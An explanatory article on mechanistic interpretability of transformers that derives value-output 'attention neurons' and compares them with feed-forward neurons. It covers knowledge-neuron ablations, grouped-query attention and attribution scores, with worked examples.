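# Reading attention value and output matrices as neurons: the method, the evidence and the limits

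## Feed-forward neurons as memories, and what an attention head computes

An attention neuron is a unit that some researchers use to describe the inner workings of a large language model. The term comes from mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to explain what a trained neural network computes by examining its weights (the numbers set during training) and the values that arise when it processes a given text. They took the idea from the feed-forward layers of the same models, whose neurons they had already studied for some years as possible stores of facts. The attention version is easier to judge after looking at the feed-forward one, which researchers have been testing for longer.

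### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Almost all current large language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use for experiments, the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens and each vector has 768 numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a word matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get one score per token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

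The residual stream is the running vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares it to a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and carries information between layers. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back, so the final vector is the token's starting vector plus the sum of all the layers' outputs. (Transformers also rescale vectors along the way, a step called layer normalisation, which most analyses leave out of their equations.) Because of this additive structure, a researcher can study what one component contributed to a prediction and split that component's output into smaller pieces that add up to it.

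Attention layers and feed-forward layers alternate in the stack. Attention layers move information between positions, so the vector at the last word of "The capital of Ireland is" can come to contain information about Ireland. Feed-forward layers process each position separately.

### The feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

A feed-forward layer multiplies its input vector by a first matrix, applies an activation function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies the outcome by a second matrix. The list of numbers in the middle is usually about four times as long as the input vector. Call the *i*-th row of the first matrix $\mathbf{r}_i$, the reading vector, and the *i*-th column of the second matrix $\mathbf{w}_i$, the writing vector. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output for an input $\mathbf{x}$ is

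$$\mathrm{FF}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i f(\mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}_i .$$

The dot product $\mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the products, so it is large when $\mathbf{x}$ points in the direction of $\mathbf{r}_i$. The activation function $f$ is non-linear. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

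Each term of the sum comes from one neuron. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as a pair of vectors, one that detects a pattern in the residual stream and one that writes a corresponding output back. The neuron's coefficient is $f(\mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{x})$. Suppose the stream had only two entries, and a ReLU neuron had the reading vector (1, −1) and the writing vector (0.5, 2). On the input (3, 1) the dot product is 2, so the neuron adds (1, 4) to the stream. On the input (1, 3) the dot product is −2, which the ReLU sets to zero, so the neuron adds nothing. The two vectors stay the same for every text, and only the coefficient changes.

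Newer models such as Llama and Mistral use a gated version of this layer. *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts* (Chen, Dejl and Toni, 2025) describes a form in which every neuron has two reading vectors. The layer takes the dot product of its input with each, passes one of the results through an activation function, and multiplies that by the other to get the neuron's coefficient. The output is still the sum of the writing vectors, each multiplied by its coefficient. Llama-2-7B has 11,008 such neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 352,000 in all.

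### Why researchers called it a memory

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, observed that the formula above is nearly identical to that of a key-value memory, a design from earlier neural-network research. Such a memory holds pairs of vectors, a key and a value in each. It compares the input with every key, uses softmax to turn the matches into weights that add up to one, and returns the weighted sum of the values. A feed-forward layer does the same with reading vectors as keys and writing vectors as values, except that nothing forces its coefficients to add up to one. (These keys and values have no connection with the keys and values of an attention head, described further on.)

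The similarity of the formulas doesn't show what the memories contain, so Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the 65,536 neurons in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text. For each neuron, they collected the 25 training passages that produced its largest coefficients, and graduate students looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of them. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. In the lower layers the patterns were mostly superficial, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes". In the upper layers they were more often topics, such as television shows. Because the method covers only the passages that excite a neuron most, it doesn't show what the neuron does on the many texts that excite it moderately.

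The same researchers studied the writing vectors with a technique now known as vocabulary projection. They multiplied each vector by the model's word matrix, as if it were a final output, and looked at which tokens scored highest. If a neuron is a memory of "this pattern, then that word", its top-scoring token should match the word that follows its strongest trigger passage. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. From layer 11 upwards the match rate rose to as much as 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected from a random guess. Even in the best layer, though, the strict version of the memory reading fails for more than 96% of neurons. One explanation the researchers offer is that the lower layers do not use the same coordinates as the word matrix.

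A follow-up paper relaxed the test. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, asked whether a neuron's 30 top-scoring tokens had some concept in common, without requiring any particular next word. They also showed why the projection is a reasonable thing to compute. If $\mathbf{e}_t$ is the word matrix's row for token $t$ and $m_i$ is the neuron's coefficient, then adding $m_i\mathbf{w}_i$ to the stream multiplies the token's probability, before rescaling, by

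$$\exp\big(m_i\,(\mathbf{e}_t \cdot \mathbf{w}_i)\big).$$

The dot product in the brackets is the same for every text, so this static score gives the neuron a fixed ranking of the vocabulary. The coefficient sets how strongly the neuron contributes on a given input.

Annotators linked 55.1% of the top tokens to a concept in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2. One GPT-2 neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". For random vectors with matching statistics, annotators still linked 22.7% and 16% of the tokens to concepts. People see themes in lists of words even when there are none, so the evidence is the difference between the two sets of figures. With function words and punctuation left out, the share fell to 19.7% and 11.8% when the researchers projected a whole layer's output instead of single neurons. The researchers also used the projections to cut the toxicity of GPT-2's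 text by almost half, by raising the weight of only 10 chosen neurons.

A layer's prediction typically combines the outputs of many neurons. In the 2020 experiments, 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons were active on a typical input, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top-scoring token was not the top token of any of its neurons.

### Knowledge neurons and ablation

If neurons are memories, some of them might hold particular facts. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, went looking for these in BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. They gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___" and scored every feed-forward neuron by its influence on the correct answer. The score comes from raising the neuron's coefficient in small steps from zero to its actual value $\bar{m}_i$ and adding up, along the way, how sensitive the answer's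 probability $P$ is to it:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(m_i) = \bar{m}_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar{m}_i)}{\partial m_i}\, d\alpha .$$

*Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* kept only the neurons that scored at least a fifth as high as the top one and recurred across many phrasings of the same fact. This left an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. The number is small partly because the paper adjusted the recurrence threshold until the average fell between two and five.

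The stronger evidence came from changing the neurons' coefficients. When Dai and colleagues set the coefficients of a fact's knowledge neurons to zero, the probability of the correct answer fell by 29% on average, and when they doubled them, it rose by 31%. Doing the same to neurons picked only for their high activity changed the probability by less than 2% either way.

Setting a component to zero is a form of ablation, the removal of a component to see what changes. Researchers also replace a component's value with its average over many texts, because zero may be a value the model never meets in normal use. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), treats such interventions as the best available evidence of what a component does. A large coefficient proves little by itself, because a later layer may cancel its effect. Each ablation takes a fresh run of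 the model, so testing every neuron of Llama-2-7B one at a time would take about 352,000 runs for a single prompt. Researchers therefore usually draw up a shortlist first, using a score that takes less computation, as Dai and colleagues did.

Ablation can also understate a component's role, because models often have spare components that take over when the main one is removed. A small effect therefore does not prove that the component contributed nothing.

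Later work has questioned whether these neurons store facts. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same search to grammar and found that BERT's choice between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" depended on two neurons, making it as localized as any fact. Setting the plural neuron to zero also lowered the probability of "scattered", a word that merely tends to occur near plural nouns. The edits changed the probabilities but reversed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of test sentences. Niu and colleagues call the thesis "at best, an oversimplification" and argue that the neurons store patterns of word use. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) describes facts that no fixed set of neurons accounts for, and adds that earlier work had neglected the attention layers. Balogh (2026), in *Darkness Visible*, reran the search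 on the last layer of GPT-2 Small and found much the same neurons for nearly every fact. Zeroing the 20 top-scoring neurons raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average. The test covered one layer and 20 prompts, and Balogh leaves open whether the original BERT result would fail in the same way.

Results from larger models are mixed. Yona and colleagues searched for neurons tied to one person or place. In Qwen2.5-7B they found, for 131 of 200 well-known names, a single neuron whose suppression damaged recall about that name and left the model otherwise working. Multiplying one neuron's coefficient by −3 removed most of what the model could recall about Barack Obama and barely affected its recall about Donald Trump. However, reversing a neuron's sign is a stronger intervention than removing it, and the effect was weaker in the six other models they tried. In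 *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) found that recalling a fact in Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B typically takes several layers, often not adjacent ones, and that for most facts a second set of layers also works. A neuron that gives access to a fact may therefore be one necessary step among several, with the fact itself spread more widely.

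The neuron is still a useful unit of analysis. The usual alternative is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to re-express a model's internal vectors as combinations of rarely active features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a set of features as those of sparse autoencoders, and that about 100 neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a similar case.

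### What one attention head computes

An attention layer has several heads that work in parallel, each adding its output to the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer. A head uses its four matrices in four steps to compute its output at a position $i$ from the vectors $\mathbf{x}_j$ at that position and all earlier ones.

1. It multiplies $\mathbf{x}_i$ by the query matrix and each $\mathbf{x}_j$ by the key matrix, giving a query $\mathbf{q}_i = W_Q\mathbf{x}_i$ and keys $\mathbf{k}_j = W_K\mathbf{x}_j$. The dot products $\mathbf{q}_i \cdot \mathbf{k}_j$, divided by a constant, go through softmax and become the attention weights $A_{ij}$, which add up to one over all $j$.
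2. It multiplies each $\mathbf{x}_j$ by the value matrix, giving a value vector $\mathbf{v}_j = W_V\mathbf{x}_j$. This vector is much shorter than $\mathbf{x}_j$, with 64 entries in GPT-2 Small against 768.
3. It takes the weighted average of the value vectors, $\mathbf{z}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\mathbf{v}_j$.
4. It multiplies the average by the output matrix and adds the result, $W_O\mathbf{z}_i$, to the residual stream at position $i$.

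Put together, the head's output is

$$\mathbf{h}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \mathbf{x}_j .$$

The product $W_O W_V$ is the OV matrix. Elhage and colleagues stress that, in the formula, the queries and keys determine which tokens the head takes information from, while the OV matrix separately determines what it writes for each token it attends to. For a given attention weight, what the head writes for a token does not depend on the position that receives it.

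Elhage and colleagues observed the effects of this separation in transformers with a single attention layer and no feed-forward layers. A head in such a model can learn that an earlier "keep" followed by "in" makes "mind" more likely, and that "keep" followed by "at" makes "bay" more likely. A head that learns both must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because its output for "keep" differs only in strength between the two contexts.

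The OV matrix of a GPT-2 Small head is 768 by 768, but everything it passes on goes through the 64 numbers of the value vector. Each number is the dot product of one row of $W_V$ with the residual stream, and it scales one column of $W_O$, which the head adds back to the stream. A feed-forward neuron has the same structure, with one vector for reading and another for writing.

Dai and colleagues had already compared attention with feed-forward layers, but they matched a head's softmax to the feed-forward activation function, which makes an attended token the counterpart of a neuron. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) instead pairs the value and output matrices and calls the resulting units "attention neurons". A feed-forward layer applies its activation function to each middle number separately, which gives those particular coordinates a special standing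 (a privileged basis). A head applies no such function between $W_V$ and $W_O$, and it averages over many positions before it writes its output. These differences raise the question of whether the rows and columns of a head's matrices are neurons too.

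## Writing an attention head as a sum of value-output units

In the previous section's formula for a head's output, $\mathbf{h}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, \mathbf{x}_j$, the OV matrix $W_O W_V$ appears as a single block. A few lines of algebra rewrite it exactly as a sum of terms, each pairing a row of the value matrix with a column of the output matrix. This holds for every standard attention head, but experiments have to test whether the individual terms mean anything.

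### The derivation

Meta's Llama-7B has 4,096 numbers in each residual-stream vector and 32 heads per layer (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023, *LLaMA*). Each head's value vectors have 4,096 / 32 = 128 entries, so its value matrix $W_V$ has 128 rows of 4,096 numbers and its output matrix $W_O$ has 128 columns of 4,096 numbers. As with a feed-forward neuron, we call row $k$ of $W_V$ the reading vector $\mathbf{r}_k$ and column $k$ of $W_O$ the writing vector $\mathbf{w}_k$.

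1. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes the dot product of each row with the vector, so entry $k$ of the value vector $W_V\mathbf{x}_j$ is $\mathbf{r}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}_j$.
2. The same multiplication also adds up the matrix's columns, each scaled by the matching entry of the vector. Applied to $W_O$, this gives
$$W_O W_V\,\mathbf{x}_j = \sum_{k=1}^{128} (\mathbf{r}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}_j)\,\mathbf{w}_k .$$
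3. Weighting by attention and summing over positions gives
$$\mathbf{h}_i = \sum_j A_{ij} \sum_{k=1}^{128} (\mathbf{r}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}_j)\,\mathbf{w}_k .$$
4. The writing vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ is the same for every position $j$, so the two sums can change places:
$$\mathbf{h}_i = \sum_{k=1}^{128} c_{ik}\,\mathbf{w}_k , \qquad c_{ik} = \sum_j A_{ij}\,(\mathbf{r}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}_j).$$

Each term of the last sum comes from one value-output unit, which consists of row $k$ of the value matrix and column $k$ of the output matrix. The number $c_{ik}$ is the unit's coefficient at position $i$.

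Moving the reading vector outside the sum gives $c_{ik} = \mathbf{r}_k \cdot \sum_j A_{ij}\mathbf{x}_j$. In this form, the head first takes a weighted average of the token vectors, and each unit then takes the dot product of its reading vector with that average. The coefficient is also the $k$-th entry of $\mathbf{z}_i$, the averaged value vector that the head multiplies by its output matrix, so a researcher can get every coefficient from a single run of the model by recording the inputs to the output matrices.

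The derivation leaves out two details of real models. Llama rescales each vector before an attention layer uses it, so $\mathbf{x}_j$ must be the rescaled vector. The scaling differs by position, and coefficients computed from the raw stream would be wrong. Some models also add constant terms, called biases, to their matrix products. Elhage and colleagues absorb these into the weights by giving every stream vector an extra entry that always equals one. *LLaMA Pro* (2024) notes that Llama's output matrix has no bias.

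### A head with two units

Suppose the stream has only two entries. The head gives attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25 to two tokens, whose vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The rows of its value matrix are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The columns of its output matrix are (1, 0), which stands for "Paris", and (0, 1), which stands for "Rome".

| | Unit 1, writes "Paris" | Unit 2, writes "Rome" |
|---|---|---|
| From token 1 (weight 0.75) | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 | 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 |
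| From token 2 (weight 0.25) | 0.25 × 1 = 0.25 | 0.25 × (−1) = −0.25 |
| Coefficient | 1 | 0.5 |

The output is 1 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.5), so the head promotes "Paris" twice as strongly as "Rome". The blended form gives the same output because the weighted average of the token vectors is (0.75, 0.25), and its dot products with the two rows are 1 and 0.5.

Swapping the attention weights makes the head attend mostly to the second token. Unit 1 keeps its coefficient of 1, because its reading vector gives the same number for both tokens. Unit 2's coefficient goes from 0.5 to −0.5, so the head now lowers the score of "Rome". In this head, only the "Rome" unit has a coefficient that depends on which token the head attends to. That description applies to these particular rows and columns, and a later section rewrites the same head with different ones.

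### The published definition and its two levels of detail

Yu and Ananiadou, in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, define the $k$-th attention neuron of a head in this way. They call column $k$ of the output matrix its "subvalue" and row $k$ of the value matrix its "subkey", the same names that they give to the writing and reading vectors of a feed-forward neuron. (They list the same shape for all four matrices of a head, which would put the subkeys in columns. The definition needs a value matrix with one row per unit, as above.)

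The derivation offers two places to stop. After step 3, the head's output is a sum with one term for every pair of a position and a unit, $A_{ij}(\mathbf{r}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}_j)\,\mathbf{w}_k$. After step 4, there is one term per unit. Yu and Ananiadou use the finer level when they count the vectors that add up to the model's final vector:

$$L \times \left(T \times H \times \tfrac{d}{H} + N\right) + 1 .$$

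Here $L$ is the number of layers, $T$ the number of tokens, $H$ the number of heads per layer, $d$ the length of a stream vector and $N$ the number of feed-forward neurons per layer. The extra one is the token's starting vector.

The per-position terms show which token each contribution came from. They also reveal cancellation, since a unit whose coefficient is close to zero may have received a large positive contribution from one token and a large negative one from another. Summing the terms gives each unit one coefficient at each position, as a feed-forward neuron has, which makes units easier to rank. Tan, He and colleagues (2025) gave each attention unit a single score of this kind in *Neural Incompatibility*, where they tried to move knowledge from a larger Llama model into a smaller one by copying units.

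For Llama-7B the counts at the summed level are

- value-output units: 32 layers × 32 heads × 128 = 131,072
- feed-forward neurons: 32 layers × 11,008 = 352,256

so there are about 2.7 feed-forward neurons for every unit. GPT-2 Large, which Yu and Ananiadou also studied, has 36 layers with 20 heads of 64 units each, or 46,080 units, against 184,320 feed-forward neurons. The order reverses at the per-position level, where the number of attention terms grows with the length of the text. In Llama-7B they outnumber the feed-forward terms from the third token on, and a ten-token prompt produces about 1.3 million of them.

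In both models a layer has as many units as the stream has entries, because the heads split the width of the stream. Software usually stores the value matrices of all heads as one large matrix and numbers the rows straight through. *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026), a paper on image generators, finds a row's head by dividing the row number by the number of units per head and rounding down. In Llama-7B, counting from zero, row 300 of a layer's value matrix is unit 44 of head 2.

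### How the units compare with feed-forward neurons

| | Feed-forward neuron | Value-output unit |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The vector at one position, after the attention layer has added its output | The vectors at that position and all earlier ones, before the attention layer adds its output |
| Read | Dot product with a fixed vector (two fixed vectors in gated layers) | Dot product with a fixed vector, at each position |
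| Scale | An activation function sets the coefficient | The attention weights average the dot products |
| Sign of the coefficient | Never negative with ReLU, either sign in gated layers | Either sign |
| Write | Coefficient times a fixed vector | Coefficient times a fixed vector |
| Number in Llama-7B | 11,008 per layer | 128 per head, 4,096 per layer |

The last step is the same for value-output units and neurons. A unit's writing vector is fixed, so vocabulary projection works on it as it does on a neuron's. Most methods for feed-forward neurons need only this vector and a coefficient, so they run on value-output units without modification. Their results may not mean the same thing, however, and the other rows of the table give reasons for doubt.

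A value-output unit has no non-linearity on its coefficient. A ReLU neuron outputs zero for every input on one side of a threshold, so it can respond to one pattern and not to the rest. With fixed attention weights, doubling the token vectors doubles a value-output unit's coefficient, and negating them negates it. Elhage and colleagues use this linearity by running a model once to record its attention weights, then running it again with those weights held fixed. In a model made only of attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens. Because value vectors have no activation function, Elhage and colleagues also list them among the vectors without a privileged basis and advise against looking for "neurons" in them.

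The attention weights depend non-linearly on the text, through softmax. At a single position $j$, the unit's contribution is therefore a non-linear factor, $A_{ij}$, times a plain dot product, $\mathbf{r}_k \cdot \mathbf{x}_j$. A gated neuron's coefficient also combines a non-linear factor (from the activation function SiLU in Llama's case, according to *LLaMA Pro*) with a plain dot product, so the value-output unit resembles a gated neuron more than a ReLU neuron. However, each gated neuron has its own gate, with its own reading vector, whereas all 128 units of a head share the same attention weights. A head can weight a token more or less, but it cannot use the attention weights to strengthen one unit for that token and weaken another.

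A value-output unit's coefficient can be positive or negative. In the two-token example, swapping the attention weights made the "Rome" unit suppress "Rome", whereas a ReLU neuron could only have stopped promoting it. A unit whose top words are all city names may therefore promote those names in one text and suppress them in the next, so the list of top words only partly describes the unit. Gated neurons also have signed coefficients, so this distinguishes the units more from older feed-forward layers than from Llama's gated ones.

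A feed-forward neuron's coefficient depends on one vector, which holds information from earlier words only if an attention layer put it there. A value-output unit's coefficient depends directly on every token the head can attend to, and on the query at the receiving position, which influences the attention weights. The same unit can therefore have a coefficient of 4 at one word and 0 at the next, even though the tokens that both words attend to are the same. Because the weights add up to one, the coefficient always lies between the smallest and largest of the individual dot products, and a token with a strong match raises it only in proportion to its share of attention.

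Everything a head adds to the stream is a combination of its 128 writing vectors, which span at most 128 of the stream's 4,096 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call such a narrow passage a bottleneck and expect bottlenecks to be unusually hard to interpret. If a head has to carry more than 128 kinds of information, it must use overlapping directions, which is called superposition, and single entries of the value vector will then mix several kinds. A feed-forward layer has 11,008 coefficients for a stream of 4,096 entries, so it is under less pressure to use superposition. The activation function and the extra width are both reasons to expect cleaner feed-forward neurons, yet Elhage and colleagues had much less success in explaining neurons than in explaining whole attention heads.

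### Shared value matrices

In many newer models the rows and columns no longer pair off one to one, because several heads share a value matrix. When a model generates text, it has to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens again for every new token. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) reduced the loading time by dividing a layer's heads into groups that each share one key matrix and one value matrix. Each head keeps its own query and output matrices. With eight groups, a large version of Google's T5 model took 0.28 seconds per sample instead of 1.51, and its average test score fell only from 47.2 to 47.1. According to *HydraHead* (2026), modern large language models predominantly use this design, called grouped-query attention. Sebastian Raschka's running tally, *Attention Mechanism Distribution* in the LLM Architecture Gallery, lists it or a close variant in 96 of 138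 model designs.

With the matrix shapes in *TransMLA* (2025), a layer with 32 heads of 128 units each, in eight groups, has 8 × 128 = 1,024 reading vectors and 32 × 128 = 4,096 writing vectors. The derivation still works head by head and gives 4,096 units, but the four heads in a group share their reading vectors. The units therefore come in sets of four with the same reading vector and different writing vectors. The coefficients within a set differ only because the four heads attend to different tokens.

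In an ordinary head, setting row $k$ of the value matrix to zero has the same effect as setting column $k$ of the output matrix to zero, since either one deletes the term $c_{ik}\mathbf{w}_k$. With grouped-query attention in which four heads share a value matrix, zeroing the column still deletes one unit, but zeroing the row deletes four. Two researchers removing the same unit could therefore get different results if they edit different matrices.

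### Other units with the same name

Papers define "attention neuron" differently. *NEAT* (Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra, 2025) repeats Yu and Ananiadou's definition, although its own method switches off only feed-forward neurons. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) defines a neuron by the value matrix alone. It writes token vectors as rows, so its neurons are columns of the value matrix, but they are the same reading vectors as above. It measures a neuron's impact by the size of its coefficients across all positions of the text, before the output matrix is applied. Two units with equal coefficients therefore count as equally important, even if one has a writing vector ten times as long and changes the stream ten times as much.

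*Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?* (2026) compares text-only models with models that also process images. It has "value neurons" of the same kind and adds "query neurons", which are single coordinates of the query matrix. Removing a query neuron changes the attention weights, and through them the coefficient of every unit in the head. A query neuron has no fixed writing vector, so the decomposition into reading, scaling and writing does not apply to it. Yu and Ananiadou instead use "query neuron" to mean a neuron, often in an earlier feed-forward layer, whose output raises the coefficient of a unit that affects the prediction directly. Comparing results across these papers therefore requires checking which matrix the neurons come from.

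### Feed-forward layers written as attention

Two papers work in the other direction and rewrite the feed-forward layer as attention. The neurons in each paper correspond to a different part of a head.

Sukhbaatar, Grave and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Self-attention with Persistent Memory*, replaced the ReLU in a feed-forward layer with softmax and dropped the biases. The layer's output becomes

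$$\mathbf{y} = \sum_i a_i\,\mathbf{w}_i , \qquad a_i = \mathrm{softmax}_i(\mathbf{r}_i \cdot \mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{r}_i$ and $\mathbf{w}_i$ are again the reading and writing vectors of neuron $i$. This is attention over a fixed list. The input acts as the query, the reading vectors as keys and the writing vectors as values, and the keys and values are the same for every text.

The "all-attention" layer merges the attention and feed-forward layers into one. It gives each head a set of extra key and value vectors, called persistent vectors, which are learned in training. The head attends to these together with the tokens of the text. On a standard test of predicting Wikipedia text character by character, an all-attention model with 114 million parameters matched a transformer with 209 million. On a word-level test, an all-attention model reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction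 error, lower being better) of 20.6, against 24.0 for the previous best model of similar size.

But the rewriting is not exact, because softmax makes the neurons share a total weight of one and ReLU does not. When Sukhbaatar and colleagues changed only the activation function and kept the feed-forward layers separate, the model did worse than the all-attention version. Their results concern a different architecture, trained from scratch, so they do not show that an existing feed-forward layer is a form of attention.

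They also don't support the idea that value coordinates are neurons. In their construction, a slot that the head can attend to corresponds to a neuron, and the attention weight on that slot corresponds to the neuron's coefficient. Dai and colleagues drew the same parallel. A value-output unit is instead a single entry of the value vector, and an all-attention layer has both kinds of unit. Each persistent value vector in the larger character-level model has 64 entries, so attending to one slot sets 64 coefficients, one for every value-output unit in the head.

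Huben and Morris (2023) proved in *Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* that one neuron in a feed-forward layer (also called a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) with the activation function SiLU exactly equals one attention head whose queries, keys and values are single numbers. SiLU multiplies a number $u$ by $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$, which lies between zero and one, so it behaves like a smoothed ReLU. The construction has four steps.

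1. Add a "bias token" to the text, and give every vector one extra entry that is 1 for the bias token and 0 for all others.
2. Restrict the head so that each token can attend only to itself and to the bias token.
3. Choose the query and key matrices so that a token's score for itself is 0 and its score for the bias token is $-\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{x}$. Softmax then gives the token an attention weight of $\sigma(\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{x})$ on itself.
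4. Use $\mathbf{r}$ as the value matrix and $\mathbf{w}$ as the output matrix. The token's own value is $\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{x}$ and the bias token's value is 0, so the head writes

$$\sigma(\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,(\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w} = \mathrm{SiLU}(\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w} .$$

The neuron from the previous section has reading vector (1, −1) and writing vector (0.5, 2). For the input (3, 1), the dot product with the reading vector is 2. The head puts a weight of 0.88 on the token and 0.12 on the bias token, so the coefficient is 0.88 × 2 = 1.76, compared with 2 for a ReLU neuron.

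Scaled versions of SiLU approximate GELU, which GPT-2 uses, with an error of at most about 0.02, and ReLU with an arbitrarily small error. Huben and Morris therefore conclude that attention heads can replace all the feed-forward layers of a transformer that uses one of these functions, with one head per neuron. In GPT-2 Large, this would add 5,120 heads to the existing 20 in every layer. The query and key weights can also implement the restriction in step 2 to any desired accuracy, but this requires longer stream vectors and makes the model hard to train.

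The theorem does not cover Llama's gated neurons, but a small change to the construction comes close. If the query matrix uses one reading vector and the value matrix uses another, the head computes $\sigma(\mathbf{r}_1 \cdot \mathbf{x})(\mathbf{r}_2 \cdot \mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{w}$, which is a gated neuron with $\sigma$ in place of Llama's SiLU.

So every SiLU neuron is an attention head with one value-output unit, but the converse does not follow for the heads of a trained model. The one-unit head switches on and off by dividing its attention between the token and a bias token whose value is zero, and the unit's own reading vector determines that division. In a Llama-7B head, 128 units share a single set of attention weights, which the head computes from separate query and key matrices and spreads over the tokens of the text. The one-unit head also has a single internal coordinate that can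 only be rescaled, whereas a head with 128 units can be written with many equivalent sets of rows and columns.

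## Scoring the units, reading them as words and switching them off

Llama-7B has 131,072 value-output units, and researchers have to score them to find out which ones matter for a particular answer, because the units are all defined in the same way. Yu and Ananiadou, who defined the units in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, also proposed two scores and tested them by switching off the components that scored highest. Their experiments are the main evidence for treating the units as neurons that hold knowledge, and several later papers reuse their scores.

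### The test questions

Yu and Ananiadou worked with GPT-2 Large and Llama-7B. They took questions from TriviaQA, a public collection of trivia questions, with six kinds of answer: languages, capitals, countries, colours, numbers and months. They kept a sentence only if the correct token was among the model's ten most likely next tokens and ranked above all other words of its kind, so "French" had to rank above "German" and "Greek". This left 1,350 sentences for GPT-2 Large and 3,141 for Llama-7B. Even in these sentences, the correct token had an average probability of only 7.1% in GPT-2 Large and 21.5% in Llama-7B.

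### The log-probability-increase score

At the last position of the sentence, where the model predicts the answer, unit $k$ adds the vector $c_k\mathbf{w}_k$ to the residual stream. Vocabulary projection turns this vector into one score per token. Ranking units by their score for the correct token is simplest, but a high score may have little effect because softmax responds only to differences between token scores. Yu and Ananiadou illustrate this with a vocabulary of four tokens. The stream gives them scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 and 0.64. The table shows the effect of adding different vectors, with the change in the natural logarithm of the first token's probability in the last column.

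| Token scores of the added vector | Probabilities afterwards | Change in log probability of token 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1, 1) | 0.20, 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 | +1.81 |
| (6, 4, 4, 4) | 0.20, 0.07, 0.20, 0.53 | +1.81 |
| (6, 2, 2, 2) | 0.64, 0.03, 0.09, 0.24 | +3.00 |
| (−6, −2, −2, −2) | 0.00, 0.09, 0.24, 0.67 | −3.97 |

The vectors (6, 4, 4, 4) and (3, 1, 1, 1) have the same effect, even though (6, 4, 4, 4) gives the first token twice the score, because both put that token two points ahead of the others. Doubling (3, 1, 1, 1) to (6, 2, 2, 2), as a larger coefficient would, strengthens the effect. Reversing the vector's sign makes it suppress the token it used to promote.

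The score for a unit is therefore the change it makes to the log probability of the correct token $t$:

$$\mathrm{Imp}(k) = \log P(t \mid \mathbf{x} + c_k\mathbf{w}_k) - \log P(t \mid \mathbf{x}).$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the stream at the last position just before the attention layer, and $P(t \mid \mathbf{x})$ is the probability the model would give $t$ if $\mathbf{x}$ were its final vector. For a feed-forward neuron, $\mathbf{x}$ also includes the output of the attention layer before it. A single run of the model supplies every stream vector and coefficient, and the rest is matrix arithmetic, so scoring the units takes far less computation than removing them one at a time.

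Yu and Ananiadou also wanted the score of a head or layer to be close to the sum of the scores of its parts. The match is only approximate. In the four-token example, adding (3, 1, 1, 1) twice raises the log probability by 3.00, but two separate scores of 1.81 add up to 3.62. In Llama-7B, the scores of individual feed-forward neurons sum to 2.5 for language questions, while scoring each feed-forward layer as a whole gives a total of 1.74. For the other five kinds of answer, the two totals differ by less than 25%.

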